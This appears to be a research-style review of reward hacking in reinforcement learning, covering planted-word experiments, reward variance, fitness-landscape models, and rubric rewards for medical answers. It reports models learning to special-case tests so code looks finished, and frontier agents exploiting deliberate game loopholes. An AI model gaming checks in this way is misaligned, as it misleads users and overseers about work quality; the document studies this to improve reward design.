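An AI company tested the role of base rates directly, in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Its researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write short texts under rules that a program could check. One prompt asked for a text on the benefits of exercise and set nine rules, including exactly five sentences, no commas and at least two uses of "energy". The score on these rules was the visible reward. The researchers also planted a hidden reward for a word that had nothing to do with the task, such as "silver", and never told the model about it. The training reward was

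(1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

where w is the weight on the hidden word. The runs lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128, and one run cost $0.64 and took half an hour. Because the word is either present or absent, nobody had to judge whether the model had hacked the reward.

For the experiment on base rates, the researchers dropped the rules and asked only for a story about an ancient forest. They rewarded a different word in each run:

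| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Above a base rate of about 1%, each doubling of the base rate saved three to five steps. This is roughly what we would expect if a word's probability p grows in proportion to p(1 − p), as in the evolutionary update. The time to reach 50% is then proportional to ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the starting probability. Scaled from the 11 steps that "forgotten" took, this formula gives 18 or 19 steps for "midnight", which took 18.

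The same formula gives only 26 steps for "copper" and 29 for "Tuesday", so the rarest words took far longer than smooth growth implies. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase. If the batch size counts answers, "Tuesday" would appear in only about one batch in five at first, and training cannot reinforce a word the model has not sampled.

"Tuesday" also fits badly into stories about ancient forests. Training on it changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The policy had switched to more adventurous stories, in which a weekday made sense. Training on "copper" caused almost no such shift, since a forest story can easily include a copper key. The words were therefore not independent behaviours, and a word's base rate does not measure how much else has to change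 with it.

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but doesn't prevent it. This holds for single words, which a language model can always produce with some small probability, but more elaborate hacks may never appear in practice. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to hack its tests through reinforcement learning alone. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so only after fine-tuning on examples of hacking, and then hacked in up to about 96% of its attempts. The initial hacking rate also doesn't determine the timing by itself. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that coding models with higher initial rates sometimes reached onset later.

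Prime Intellect's researchers then kept the prompts and the hidden word fixed and changed how they calculated the visible reward:

| Visible reward | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts had the word |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check must pass | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
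| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when every check had to pass. This is consistent with the reversal in the medical example, because the word was not one of the checks and was rewarded whether or not they passed. A conjunctive reward protects a rare criterion only from the other criteria in its group. The checks were also nearly impossible to pass together. If nine independent checks each passed in two-thirds of texts, all nine would pass in under 3% of texts, and some of the real checks were probably much harder.

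Prime Intellect's explanation for the table is "competing gradients", meaning that each step carries only a little information and the parts of the reward compete for it. On this account, most of the learning goes to the visible reward if the model can still improve it, and the remaining learning goes to the hidden word when the visible reward is already at its maximum or out of reach.

However, if the push is reward times variation, there should be no such competition. If the word and the checks were independent, the push on "silver" would be w·p(1 − p) regardless of the visible score. Competition could come from dividing by the standard deviation, if the trainer does this. Suppose the hidden part of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 within a group and the visible part adds an independent 0.1. The total standard deviation is then 0.11 instead of 0.05, which cuts the push on the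 word by more than half. The two rewards also act on the same network parameters, so a strong push from one can interfere with the other.

Another experiment added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, yet the model took up the word even more readily. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the new rule capped the visible score, since many ordinary words contain a "v", and left the hidden reward as the only way to improve. The rule was also a weak deterrent. Breaking it would lower the visible score by only a tenth, because that score averaged ten checks, so adding "silver" would still raise the total reward whenever w exceeded 1/11. If a text already had a "v", adding "silver" brought no further penalty.

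Instructions in the prompt had odd effects. The 1-billion-parameter model took off at step 64 with no instruction, at step 41 when told not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when told that it could optimise for any scoring pattern. A 3-billion-parameter version took off at step 66 with no instruction and at step 53 with the ban, but did not take off within 100 steps when it had permission. Perhaps mentioning metals made "silver" more likely even though the instruction banned them. By contrast, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that explicit bans on hacking delayed and reduced it, but did not prevent it, in coding tasks with four different models.

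Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within groups of answers. The variance stayed near zero at first, rose as "silver" spread over roughly 20 steps, and fell again once nearly every text contained the word. In every run with hacking, it peaked within two steps of takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of the texts contained "silver". This is mostly expected, because a yes-or-no reward earned by a share p of the texts has variance p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. The peak confirms that the push is strongest when about half the texts contain the word, but it gives little warning of hacking.

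These experiments used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and one type of hack, a planted word. Prime Intellect reports one onset for each setting and no spread across repeated runs, so the difference between 47 and 51 steps may be noise, though the difference between 38 and 77 is less likely to be.

### When the reward barely varies

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general result about variation. They consider any language model that writes one token at a time and trains by policy gradient on a reward model's scores. The *reward variance* is the variance of those scores across the answers that the current policy would write to a prompt. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

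(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

The bound applies to both the proxy reward and the true value. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The policy moves slowly when the variance is low because its objective is nearly flat there. The gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives that would let the gradient grow quickly.

The bound does not include the reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give nearly identical scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a policy with a separate parameter for every output, training on such a model can raise the true value arbitrarily slowly, while training on an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model only needs to score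 one good answer much higher than everything else.

Their experiments used a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on this reward, on five reward models that imitated it imperfectly, and on a version of the true reward that kept its rankings but squeezed its scores together. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the second correlation to 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. The squeezed version did worse than less accurate models, and training on one imperfect model beat training on the true reward for the first few passes.

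With longer training on a proxy, the true value levelled off sooner and could fall. A reward's variance affects how fast the policy moves, and its accuracy affects whether the policy moves in a useful direction, so a reward with high variance and low accuracy leads quickly to hacking. In the medical example, the easy step of mentioning side effects accounts for 74% of the variance of the additive reward, so it is most of what the policy can learn from that reward at first.

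Reward variance also depends on the policy. The same reward model can give one policy's answers clearly different scores and another policy's answers almost the same score, so the parts of a reward that are easy to raise can differ between policies.

### Whether training gets stuck like a walk

The local peaks of the NK model matter for training only if a policy can get stuck on them. For a policy that makes its choices independently, it can. Assuming no two neighbouring options have equal scores, the argument is short:

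1. With the other probabilities fixed, the expected reward is a straight-line function of pᵢ. Unless the pay for choice i is exactly zero, moving pᵢ one way or the other raises the reward.
2. If several choices are still random and all have zero pay, changing two or more of their probabilities together can raise the reward. The policy is at a saddle and not at a maximum.
3. At a local maximum, the policy therefore always produces the same option. It is a local maximum exactly when that option is a local peak.

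Small training steps have a close counterpart in population genetics. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) shows that when selection is weak, the frequencies of gene variants change as if each gene were a player in a game where all players receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. In *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) prove that such a population with two genes ends with a single variant of each from almost every starting point, and this final combination is a local fitness peak.

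Even this policy differs from an adaptive walk, because its starting probabilities determine whether there is a valley. In the earlier example of reciprocal sign epistasis, the option 00 scores 3, 10 scores 2, 01 scores 1 and 11 scores 4. An adaptive walk that starts at 00 stays there, because either change alone lowers the score. For the policy, making the first change raises the expected score if it makes the second more than a quarter of the time, and making the second raises it if it makes the first more than half the time. A policy that starts with each change at 10% therefore settles on 00, while one that starts with the first at 60% and the second at 30% climbs to 11.

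The peaks no longer trap the policy if it can put any probability on any whole output. The best output always scores above the policy's average, so its parameter always rises. Mei and colleagues prove that exact policy gradient then reaches the best output from any start with non-zero probabilities, and that the shortfall in average reward eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. But the constant in this bound depends on how low the best output's probability falls during training.

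One of their examples has three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it is close to the best option after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, getting that close takes more than 7,000 steps. The second-best option is then five times as likely as the best at the start and gets more than four times the push. The policy soon chooses it almost always, which raises the average reward to nearly 0.9. By then the best option is rare and its reward is only slightly above average, so the push on it is tiny.

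*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that in tasks with many steps, this slow phase can last exponentially long or longer. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace it to outputs worse than the current favourite, which lower the average and make the favourite look better than it is. Their modified gradient gives these outputs little or no weight, which makes the slow phase much shorter. They also construct a case in which the method gets stuck because the policy uses the same parameters in different situations.

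Language models fall between the two extremes. Each token depends on those before it, so a model can learn to change the routine that reads dates whenever it has changed the one that writes them. But it has far fewer parameters than possible outputs, and raising one output's probability also changes the probabilities of others. These restrictions can bring traps back. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a problem in which a policy with shared features has exponentially many local maxima, even though there is only one situation and the rewards are fixed. That result concerns learning from logged data, and nobody has shown that large language models meet such traps in ordinary training. The distinction between a trap and a plateau may matter little in practice, because a run of 500 steps will end before it crosses a plateau that takes 7,000.

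A search can also get past a valley through changes that leave the score the same. An adaptive walk excludes such changes, but biological populations drift through them. Many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape, and long chains of single mutations connect them while preserving that shape. A population can drift along such a *neutral network* until it is one step from something better. Pass-or-fail tests create similar networks because many programs fail in the same way or pass equally well. GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt when all its answers tie, but updates from other prompts still move the policy and may bring it near a repair or a hack.

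A policy may also favour shortcuts early in training for reasons unrelated to peaks. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The network first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the top-left region, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Each improvement was fairly sudden and came with a jump in a measure of the policy's complexity. This matches a theory in which learning trades performance against simplicity. Under that theory, the network learns to head for the corner first because doing so is simple, even if no valley blocks the way to the better policy. The experiment shows that such stages can occur, but its environment was tiny,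 so it doesn't establish how common they are in language models.

The assumption of small moves is weakest for models that reason about how someone will score their work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let agents play a series of text games with a deliberate loophole, and kept the earlier games in the agents' context. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they found the loophole, and after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never hacked in this setting. The change happened within a single trajectory, without any training step.

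Reasoning changes the base rate in the pay-times-variation rule. A program that detects the test and fakes its result may be many edits away from anything the model usually writes, so random variation would almost never produce it. But a model that works out what the test checks can write the whole program in one attempt. If the program passes, the next update makes that reasoning more likely.

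## When climbing the proxy lowers the true value

Reward hacking involves two landscapes over the same options, one for the proxy reward R and one for the true value V. It happens when a change raises R but lowers V. A policy that gets stuck on a poor local peak has failed to improve, but it has not necessarily hacked its reward. Ruggedness describes only R, so it can help predict where a climb will stop, but not whether V rose or fell along the way.

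### A coding example with two choices

Suppose a coding model chooses whether to solve the task (choice a) and whether to special-case the tests (choice b), which means adding lines that recognise each test and print the expected answer. A program that only special-cases is worse for its users than no program, because it looks finished. A program that does both works today, but its special cases will hide later faults. The table gives the true value of each program and three possible proxy rewards.

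| Program | V | Additive R | Interacting R | Swapped R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves the task (a) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Special-cases the tests (b) | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The additive reward gives 0.6 for solving and 0.8 for special-casing. The interacting reward could come from a judge model that lowers a program's score when its real code and its special cases conflict. The swapped reward is the same except that it gives more for solving than for special-casing.

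With the additive reward, the landscape has no valleys, and every adaptive walk ends at the program that does both, where V is 0.3. Each walk includes one hack, because adding the special cases raises R by 0.8 and lowers V by 0.5 or 0.7, depending on which choice came first.

The interacting reward has two peaks, one at each program that makes a single choice. A random-step walk that starts at neither peak is equally likely to end at either, so V averages 0.25. A steepest walk always ends at special-casing, where V is −0.5. The random-step walks that end at the honest program are stuck at the lower peak of R, but that program has the highest V. Getting stuck prevents hacking here, because a search that found the highest peak of R would always special-case.

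With the swapped reward, the honest program scores highest on R, and both an exhaustive search and a steepest walk find it. A random-step walk still ends at special-casing half the time. Local search alone causes those hacks, so a better optimiser would remove them, whereas with the original interacting reward it would make hacking certain.

The two interacting rewards are mirror images. They have the same number of peaks, at the same heights, and the same interaction of −1.2 between the choices. Any statistic of ruggedness is therefore the same for both, even though one rewards cheating most and the other rewards honest work most.

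### How V changes along a gradient climb

When a policy moves in small steps along the gradient of R, V changes at the rate

∇R · ∇V

This product is the sum of each parameter's effect on R times its effect on V. A parameter adds to the sum if it raises both R and V, and subtracts from it if it raises R but lowers V.

Let p_a and p_b be the probabilities that the policy solves the task and that it special-cases the tests, and suppose it makes the two choices independently. The expected interacting reward is 0.6p_a + 0.8p_b − 1.2p_a·p_b, so its slopes are

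∂R/∂p_a = 0.6 − 1.2p_b

∂R/∂p_b = 0.8 − 1.2p_a

Special-casing and solving the task each lower the incentive for the other, so whichever increases faster suppresses the slower one. Once the policy special-cases more than half the time, solving the task lowers the expected reward, so training suppresses it. Once the policy solves the task more than two-thirds of the time, training suppresses special-casing instead.

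In the simplest case, the probabilities are the parameters and both start at zero. Near the start, ∇R · ∇V is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2, so an early check would show V improving even though special-casing is spreading faster than honest work. Expected V peaks at only about 0.03, when the policy special-cases about a fifth of its programs. The share of programs that solve the task peaks at 23% and then falls to zero. By the end, the policy always special-cases and V is −0.5, although R has risen at every step.

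The outcome depends on the starting point. With these slopes, the policy ends at the honest program if it initially solves the task at least 17 percentage points more often than it special-cases. If training adjusts log-odds, base rates matter even more, because each term in ∇R · ∇V also contains the square of that behaviour's variation.

A policy that initially solves the task half the time and special-cases in 5% of programs has an expected V of 0.47. If it is trained on the interacting reward, which is rugged, it climbs to the honest program and V rises to 1. If it is trained on the smooth, additive reward, it ends up both solving the task and special-casing, and V falls to 0.3. The hypothesis that ruggedness makes shortcuts more likely therefore can't hold for every pair of R and V, and at best describes what usually happens.

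### Proxies that no search can hack

One way to avoid depending on the starting point is to require that no change can raise R while lowering V. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If there are no two such policies, the pair is unhackable, and a designer can optimise the proxy without knowing anything about the search.

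Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it scores one combination above another, that combination is worth at least as much to the owner. Ignoring differences in the rooms' worth can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts all three equally is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen.

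This safety disappears when the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and every room is worth 1. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, so R is 0.9 and V is 1.9. Switching to a policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else raises R to 1 but lowers V to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the set of policies leaves room to vary every action probability at least slightly, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same score or rank them exactly as V does. The argument is easiest when a policy can decide at the start, at random, which of two other policies to follow:

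1. Suppose R and V are unhackable and neither is constant. Then one policy is best on both and another is worst on both.
2. Mix these two, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Both R and V rise steadily with λ.
3. Any other policy has the same R as one of these mixtures and the same V as one of them. Suppose it matches λ = 0.4 on R and λ = 0.7 on V. Switching from it to the mixture with λ = 0.55 would then raise R and lower V, which is a hack.
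4. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so R and V rank all policies in the same order.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to V, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. Language models choose their outputs at random, so they are closer to the first case. The theorem does not strictly cover them, because a model has too few parameters to vary every probability independently.

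A hackable reward may not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, although a policy that solved it and left the dishes dirty would make the robot's reward hackable. The definition of hackability counts every pair of policies equally, whether or not training would move from one to the other.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this condition too strict for practical use and replace it with one based on a *base policy*, such as the model before training. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with V over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if optimising that proxy makes V lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, where a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow, average speed is a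 reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as those cars behave like human drivers. Optimising average speed breaks the correlation and makes commutes longer.

The coding example satisfies this condition. For the policy that solves half its tasks and special-cases in 5% of programs, the interacting reward has a correlation of 0.84 with V, and the additive reward has a correlation of 0.71. Searching for the best option on the interacting reward ends at V = −0.5, but climbing the gradient of the same reward ends at V = 1. A high correlation at the start is compatible with both outcomes because the policy rarely special-cases, so the disagreement between R and V hardly affects the correlation.

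Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the policy for moving away from behaviour on which the proxy is known to work. They prove a lower bound on how much V improves under such a penalty, and the penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates better with V. They recommend measuring the move with the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. In the later *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with V, instead of a single one.

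### Why V can fall without any local peaks

A policy's expected return is its expected total reward. It equals the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that situation times how often the policy does so. (In tasks with many steps, later visits usually count for less.) The return is therefore linear in these visit frequencies. If one policy earns 2 and another earns 4, a policy whose frequencies lie halfway between theirs earns 3. A linear function has no separate hills, so no reward is rugged in the space of visit frequencies.

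Ruggedness returns only when the policy's moves are restricted, as with the policy described earlier that makes its choices independently and can get stuck on a local peak. A measure of a reward's ruggedness therefore means little unless it is reported with the moves it assumes, and those moves resemble what training can do.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the linear form to explain why V often rises before it falls. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper treats R and V as arrows in the space of visit frequencies and measures the angle θ between them, ignoring any part of a reward that no policy can affect. The angle is zero exactly when R and V rank all policies in the same order.

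The possible visit frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides, because no frequency can be negative and the rules of the environment limit how the frequencies can vary together. Inside the shape, the steepest way to raise the proxy R is to follow its arrow, which also raises the true value V if the angle θ between their arrows is below 90°. When the climb reaches a side, it has to continue along that side, and the new direction may lower V.

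Suppose a person is crossing a room where V increases towards the east and R increases in a direction 60° north of east. Each metre walked in the direction of increasing R also takes the person half a metre east, so V rises too. The person then reaches a wall that runs 30° west of north. Sliding along the wall still raises R, at half the earlier rate, but each metre now takes the person half a metre west. V therefore falls as fast as it rose before, even though R has no local peaks in the room where the person could get stuck.

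The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop, if the designer knows an upper limit on θ:

1. Moving at an angle φ to R's arrow raises R in proportion to cos φ.
2. The arrow for V may point up to θ further away from the direction of movement. Some possible V therefore falls if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ.
3. Training should stop when the gain in R per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its full rate, meaning the rate of movement straight along R's arrow.

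With θ = 30°, the rule stops the climb when R rises at less than half the full rate per unit of distance. Distance is the change in visit frequencies, not the number of training steps. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rate at which R rises only decreases on a steepest climb, so the rule doesn't stop the climb at a temporary slowdown.

They tested the theory on small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. As they optimised the proxy harder, V rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They computed policies by exact planning, so none of these falls came from a search stuck on a local peak. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as one possible V would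 decrease, even if most others would still increase. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

In the coding example, where the policy writes a single program, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between R and V over the four programs, all weighted equally. This gives 87° for the additive reward, 95° for the interacting one and 70° for the swapped one. The angle distinguishes the two interacting rewards, which no ruggedness statistic can do. But computing it requires knowing V for every program, or at least estimating V from a sample that experts have judged.

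### Pairs of NK landscapes

Paired NK landscapes, suggested earlier as a test of the hypothesis, can be built to any chosen correlation. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, give a method for this, although they designed it to study optimisation with several goals. Two goals are enough here, and the method works as follows:

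1. Choose N and K, and use the same interaction partners for both landscapes.
2. Choose a correlation ρ between −1 and 1. For each entry in the lookup tables, draw two normal random numbers with correlation 2 sin(πρ/6).
3. Convert each number to its percentile. The results are two uniform numbers between 0 and 1 with correlation ρ. Put the first in the table for R and the second in the table for V.

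Each contribution to R has correlation ρ with the matching contribution to V and is independent of the others, so the correlation between the two scores is also ρ on average, regardless of K. Verel and colleagues checked this by listing all 262,144 options on landscapes with N = 18 and K from 2 to 10, and the measured correlations were very close to ρ.

They also counted the options that no other option beats on one score without losing on the other. Once a policy reaches such an option, every option with a higher R has a lower V, so any further gain on the proxy is a hack. The number of these options changed by several orders of magnitude with ρ, the similarity between proxy and true value, but K, the ruggedness, had little effect on it. Ruggedness does affect whether a walk reaches one of them.

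Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated firm fits the same scheme. With G independent goals, each goal's correlation with their average is 1/√G, or 0.71 for two goals and 0.35 for eight. This helps explain why pursuing a single goal became less useful as the number of ignored goals grew.

A rough calculation shows what to expect at the two extremes of K. Take N = 100 and ρ = 0.5, start from a random option, and measure changes in standard deviations of the scores across all options:

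| | No interaction (K = 0) | Full interaction (K = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Where a steepest walk ends on R | about 8 above average | under 3 above average |
| Average gain in V | about 4 | about 1.3 |
| Chance that V ends below its start | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 6 |

For the same similarity between the proxy R and the true value V, climbing R is far more likely to lower V on the rugged landscape. This supports the hypothesis, but shortcuts and valleys are not the reason. The walk without interaction makes about 50 improvements to R, and their effects on V largely average out. The walk with full interaction makes only one or two large jumps, so its effect on V depends on very few draws.

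The policy also hacks many individual choices on the smooth landscape. With ρ = 0.5 and no interaction, about a third of the changes that raise R lower V. Overall V still improves because the other two-thirds outweigh them, so a designer who looks only at overall V would miss the hacked dimensions.

Peaks shared by the two landscapes also matter, because a walk that stops at one has reached a point where no single change would improve V. *Evolving generalists via dynamic sculpting of rugged landscapes* makes its pairs by copying one landscape and reversing the sign of some contributions, so that whatever raises them on one lowers them on the other. With 9 of 12 contributions kept and 3 reversed, the correlation is 0.5. In simulations of 1,000 pairs per setting, a larger share of peaks coincided at higher K, even with the same number of contributions kept. One reason may be that high peaks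 cluster together when K is low but spread out more evenly when it is high. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (Tanaka, Takadama and Sato, 2026) also reports more overlap between the local peaks of different goals when K and ρ both increased. Ruggedness thus shortens a climb but also makes it more likely to end at a peak of V.

All these models place the disagreements between R and V at random, while the hypothesis assumes that shortcuts are simpler than honest work. An experimenter could use sign reversal to build in that assumption, making each reversed contribution depend on one choice and each of the others on many, so that hacks take one step and real improvements take several. Comparing this arrangement with its opposite, at the same ρ and the same average K, would test the mechanism. Because a language model differs from an adaptive walk in the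 ways already described, the simulation would only show whether the reasoning works for adaptive walks.

### Imperfect proxies in evolution

Biologists face a version of this problem when they use a measured trait, such as how strongly a protein binds to DNA, as a proxy for fitness. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* (Srivastava and Payne, 2022) studies the case where the best value of the trait is low or intermediate. In the paper's model, fitness is highest at an optimal trait value and falls on both sides along a bell-shaped curve.

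Answer length is a similar case. Suppose a model can add three passages of 200, 300 and 500 words, and the ideal answer has 500 words. Length is an additive proxy with a single peak at 1,000 words. The true value V has two peaks, one with only the longest passage and one with the two shorter ones. If V follows a bell curve in length with a width parameter of 500 words, it is 0.37 for the empty answer, 1 at either peak and 0.37 with all three passages. A walk that keeps adding passages first improves the answer and then undoes the improvement. Here the proxy is smooth and the true value is rugged, which reverses the usual form of the hypothesis.

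Srivastava and Payne find that selection for low or intermediate trait values tends to make the fitness landscape more rugged than the trait landscape. In their models, this usually does little harm to a population that climbs fitness itself, because the extra local peaks are nearly as high as the highest one. Many of their results also held for 1,137 measured landscapes of protein–DNA binding. When the optimum is at the lowest trait value, the two landscapes contain the same types of sign epistasis and are equally rugged, even though every step that raises the trait lowers fitness. The same was true of the mirror-image rewards.

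Random error in a proxy works differently from a consistent bias. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each individual inherits a genetic value with small mutations, but selection acts only on the sum of that value and luck. The individuals with the highest sums become the parents of the next generation. In simulations with 100,000 individuals, choosing fewer parents sped up genetic improvement up to a point. Choosing still fewer slowed it down, because the chosen parents were mostly lucky and the population lost some of its best genes.

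Talyigás and colleagues call this an instance of Goodhart's law, but it isn't reward hacking as defined here, because the population still improves, only more slowly. Offspring do not inherit their parents' luck, so it cannot build up. But if a reward scores special-casing too highly every time it occurs, training reinforces the habit and the error accumulates. Random errors can still lower V in a single round of strong selection if extreme errors are common enough, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows for errors with heavier tails than the true value.

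## Rewards added up from separate criteria

The additive reward in the coding example had no valleys, and every walk that climbed it ended up special-casing the tests. Designers use the same kind of sum for tasks whose results no program can check, such as medical advice. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

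R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

If each criterion counts as one choice, a reward that adds up separate criteria is an NK landscape with K = 0. Meeting one more criterion raises the reward by the same amount whatever else the answer contains, so the only peak is an answer that meets them all. Choices of wording, however, can interact. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints a rubric for a question about the typical age for a childhood elbow injury. One criterion requires a brief, direct answer, while others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Text added to meet those criteria can make the answer fail the one on brevity, even though the verdicts are simply added up.

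A sum also gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. One training rubric grades answers to a person who asks what is causing their neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria are worth 233 points in total. Listing concrete urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which is already in the question, earns 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury earns 7. An answer that omits the warning signs can therefore more than make up the loss with two easy sentences worth 15 points.

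### Coverage up, appropriateness down

That rubric comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter language model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. They then measured the policy's *coverage* and *appropriateness* on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on for common situations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these criteria out of training, so appropriateness can stand in for the true value.

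Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The trained scores are averages over three runs. In a repeat of the smaller model's runs, scored on 300 prompts, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

The 4-billion-parameter model's answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One criterion requires the emergency referral to be concise enough not to distract the user from seeking care.

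The direction of the change is better established than its size, which depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave these scores, agrees with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician does. Under a judge from the same model family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8 points. Two judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where their preference was consistent.

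### Changing only the aggregation

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model before training to sort each checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as one description. An answer earns a group's points only if it satisfies the whole description. For the car accident, the groups are emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Each description ends with a *failure clause*, a condition, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent, under which the answer gets none of the group's points whatever else it contains.

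ProRubric changes both the wording and the aggregation, so the researchers also ran controls that kept every criterion word for word. One put the original criteria into ProRubric's groups. Another had the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. Other runs kept the sum and changed something else:

| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
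| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
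| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 |

Grouping the original criteria recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and scoring the whole list recovers 10.7. The pattern is the same for the larger model, with 29.5 for the sum, 40.9 for groups, and 47.6 for the whole-list score.

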